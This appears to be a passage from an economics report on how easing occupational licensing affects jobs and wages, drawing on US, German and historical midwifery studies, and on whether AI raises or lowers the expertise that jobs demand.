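Governments can also make licences easier to get. Most of the evidence comes from cases where rules became stricter. Makridis and McLaughlin (2024), in *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries*, used software to find the licensing rules in state regulations from 2017 to 2022, and counted words such as "shall" and "must" to measure how restrictive they were. When an occupational group faced 10 percent more restrictions, hourly wages were 3.3 percent higher and employment was 4.4 percent lower.

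The word count is a crude measure. Idaho requires plumbing apprentices to pay a registration fee and complete four years of supervised work, and each requirement adds one to the total, although the four years are a much bigger obstacle. The measure also covers broad groups, such as all construction work, so it can't show which licence mattered. Cutting restrictions by 10 percent might not raise employment by 4.4 percent, since new workers need time to train and employers may keep asking for the old qualification.

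Many American licensing reforms concern workers who move between states. Since Arizona began in 2019, more than 20 states have adopted universal recognition, which lets someone licensed elsewhere get a local licence without repeating the training. Makridis and McLaughlin cite a study by Johnson and Kleiner in which people in occupations with state-specific licensing exams were 36 percent less likely to move between states than people in other occupations. They also cite Bae and Timmons, who found that universal recognition raised the share of people in work.

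Nursing is a less encouraging case. The Nurse Licensure Compact lets a nurse licensed in one member state work in all of them. Christina DePasquale and Kevin Stange found no sign that joining the compact raised nurses' employment or their moves between states, even near state borders. One likely reason is that all states already used the same national examination, so transferring a licence was already fairly easy. Recognising other states' licences seems to help most where people previously had to requalify, and it does nothing for displaced workers who have never held a licence.

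Germany came closer to a general easing in 2004, when it stopped requiring a master craftsman's certificate to run a business in 53 of its 94 craft trades, including tiling. Davud Rostam-Afschar found that people became much more likely to start a business in these trades, while owners were about as likely to give up as before. Steady exit rates are weak evidence that customers weren't disappointed, because a bad tiler can stay in business for years. In 2020 the government restored the requirement in 12 trades, including coopering. The 2004 reform affected business owners, not ordinary employees, so it provides evidence about displaced craftsmen who want to work for themselves but little about clerks looking for jobs.

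Relaxing licence requirements can lead to more deaths in some occupations. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues studied American midwives in the early twentieth century, when states and cities began to license them at different times, and found that licensing cut deaths among mothers by roughly 7 percent. Medicine has changed greatly since then, but this is one of the few studies that compare a dangerous occupation with and without licensing. It suggests keeping the examination but shortening the parts of a course that an applicant already knows.

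The economist Edward Timmons, who co-wrote the universal recognition study, argues that disruption from AI makes licensing reform more urgent. The existing evidence best supports his argument for licences that workers already hold and for occupations where mistakes do little harm. For the clerk who wants to become a practical nurse, the useful reform would be credit for what she already knows, which none of these studies tested.

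### Whether AI lowers the expertise that jobs demand

AI may narrow or widen the skill gap, depending on which of an occupation's tasks it takes over. Satellite navigation removed the hardest part of a taxi driver's job, knowing the streets, so more people could do the work. Accounting software removed the easy part of bookkeeping, and the remaining work needed more judgement.

David Autor and Neil Thompson tested this idea on four decades of American data. Wages rose and employment fell in occupations where automation removed the less expert tasks. The opposite happened where it removed the expert tasks, because less qualified people could enter. Easier entry therefore tends to come with lower pay, which matters to a displaced worker who hopes to regain her old wage.

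Recent evidence on AI is also mixed. Burning Glass Institute's *How GenAI Could Change The Value of Expertise*, a summary of work with Harvard Business School, forecasts that AI will affect nearly 50 million American jobs. Entry-level posts may shrink in fields where people learn a lot on the job, while specialised jobs may open up where AI lowers the technical barrier. Charter, which interviewed one of the researchers, reports the same split. These forecasts are based on what the jobs involve.

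Several of the successful American training programmes prepare people for IT support, which seems to be getting harder to enter. NPower (2026), which trains people for technology jobs, reports research in which employers wanted two to three years of experience even from early-career workers. People without degrees used to gain that experience through help desk work and data entry, much of which AI now does.

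Litsardopoulos (2025), in *The paradox of AI and qualification requirements*, compared the qualifications that British employers asked for in job adverts over a year. Overall, demand for bachelor's degrees fell and demand for vocational and other qualifications just below that level rose, but in IT and sales demand for bachelor's degrees rose. Litsardopoulos suggests that people with vocational qualifications can now match graduates in some jobs by using AI tools, while other jobs need more expertise than before. The adverts fit this explanation, but one year of data without any measure of AI use can't rule out others, such as employers hiring fewer graduates because the economy was weak.

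AI can also narrow the skill gap by coaching newcomers. Litsardopoulos cites evidence that new employees with AI tools performed as well as colleagues with more than six months' experience. A displaced clerk could benefit from this in any job an employer is free to give her. But licence requirements stay the same until a legislature or licensing board changes them. Even if software could safely guide a beginner through checking doses and keeping patients' records, the practical nursing course would be just as long, and more of it would serve to close the credential gap rather than the skill gap.
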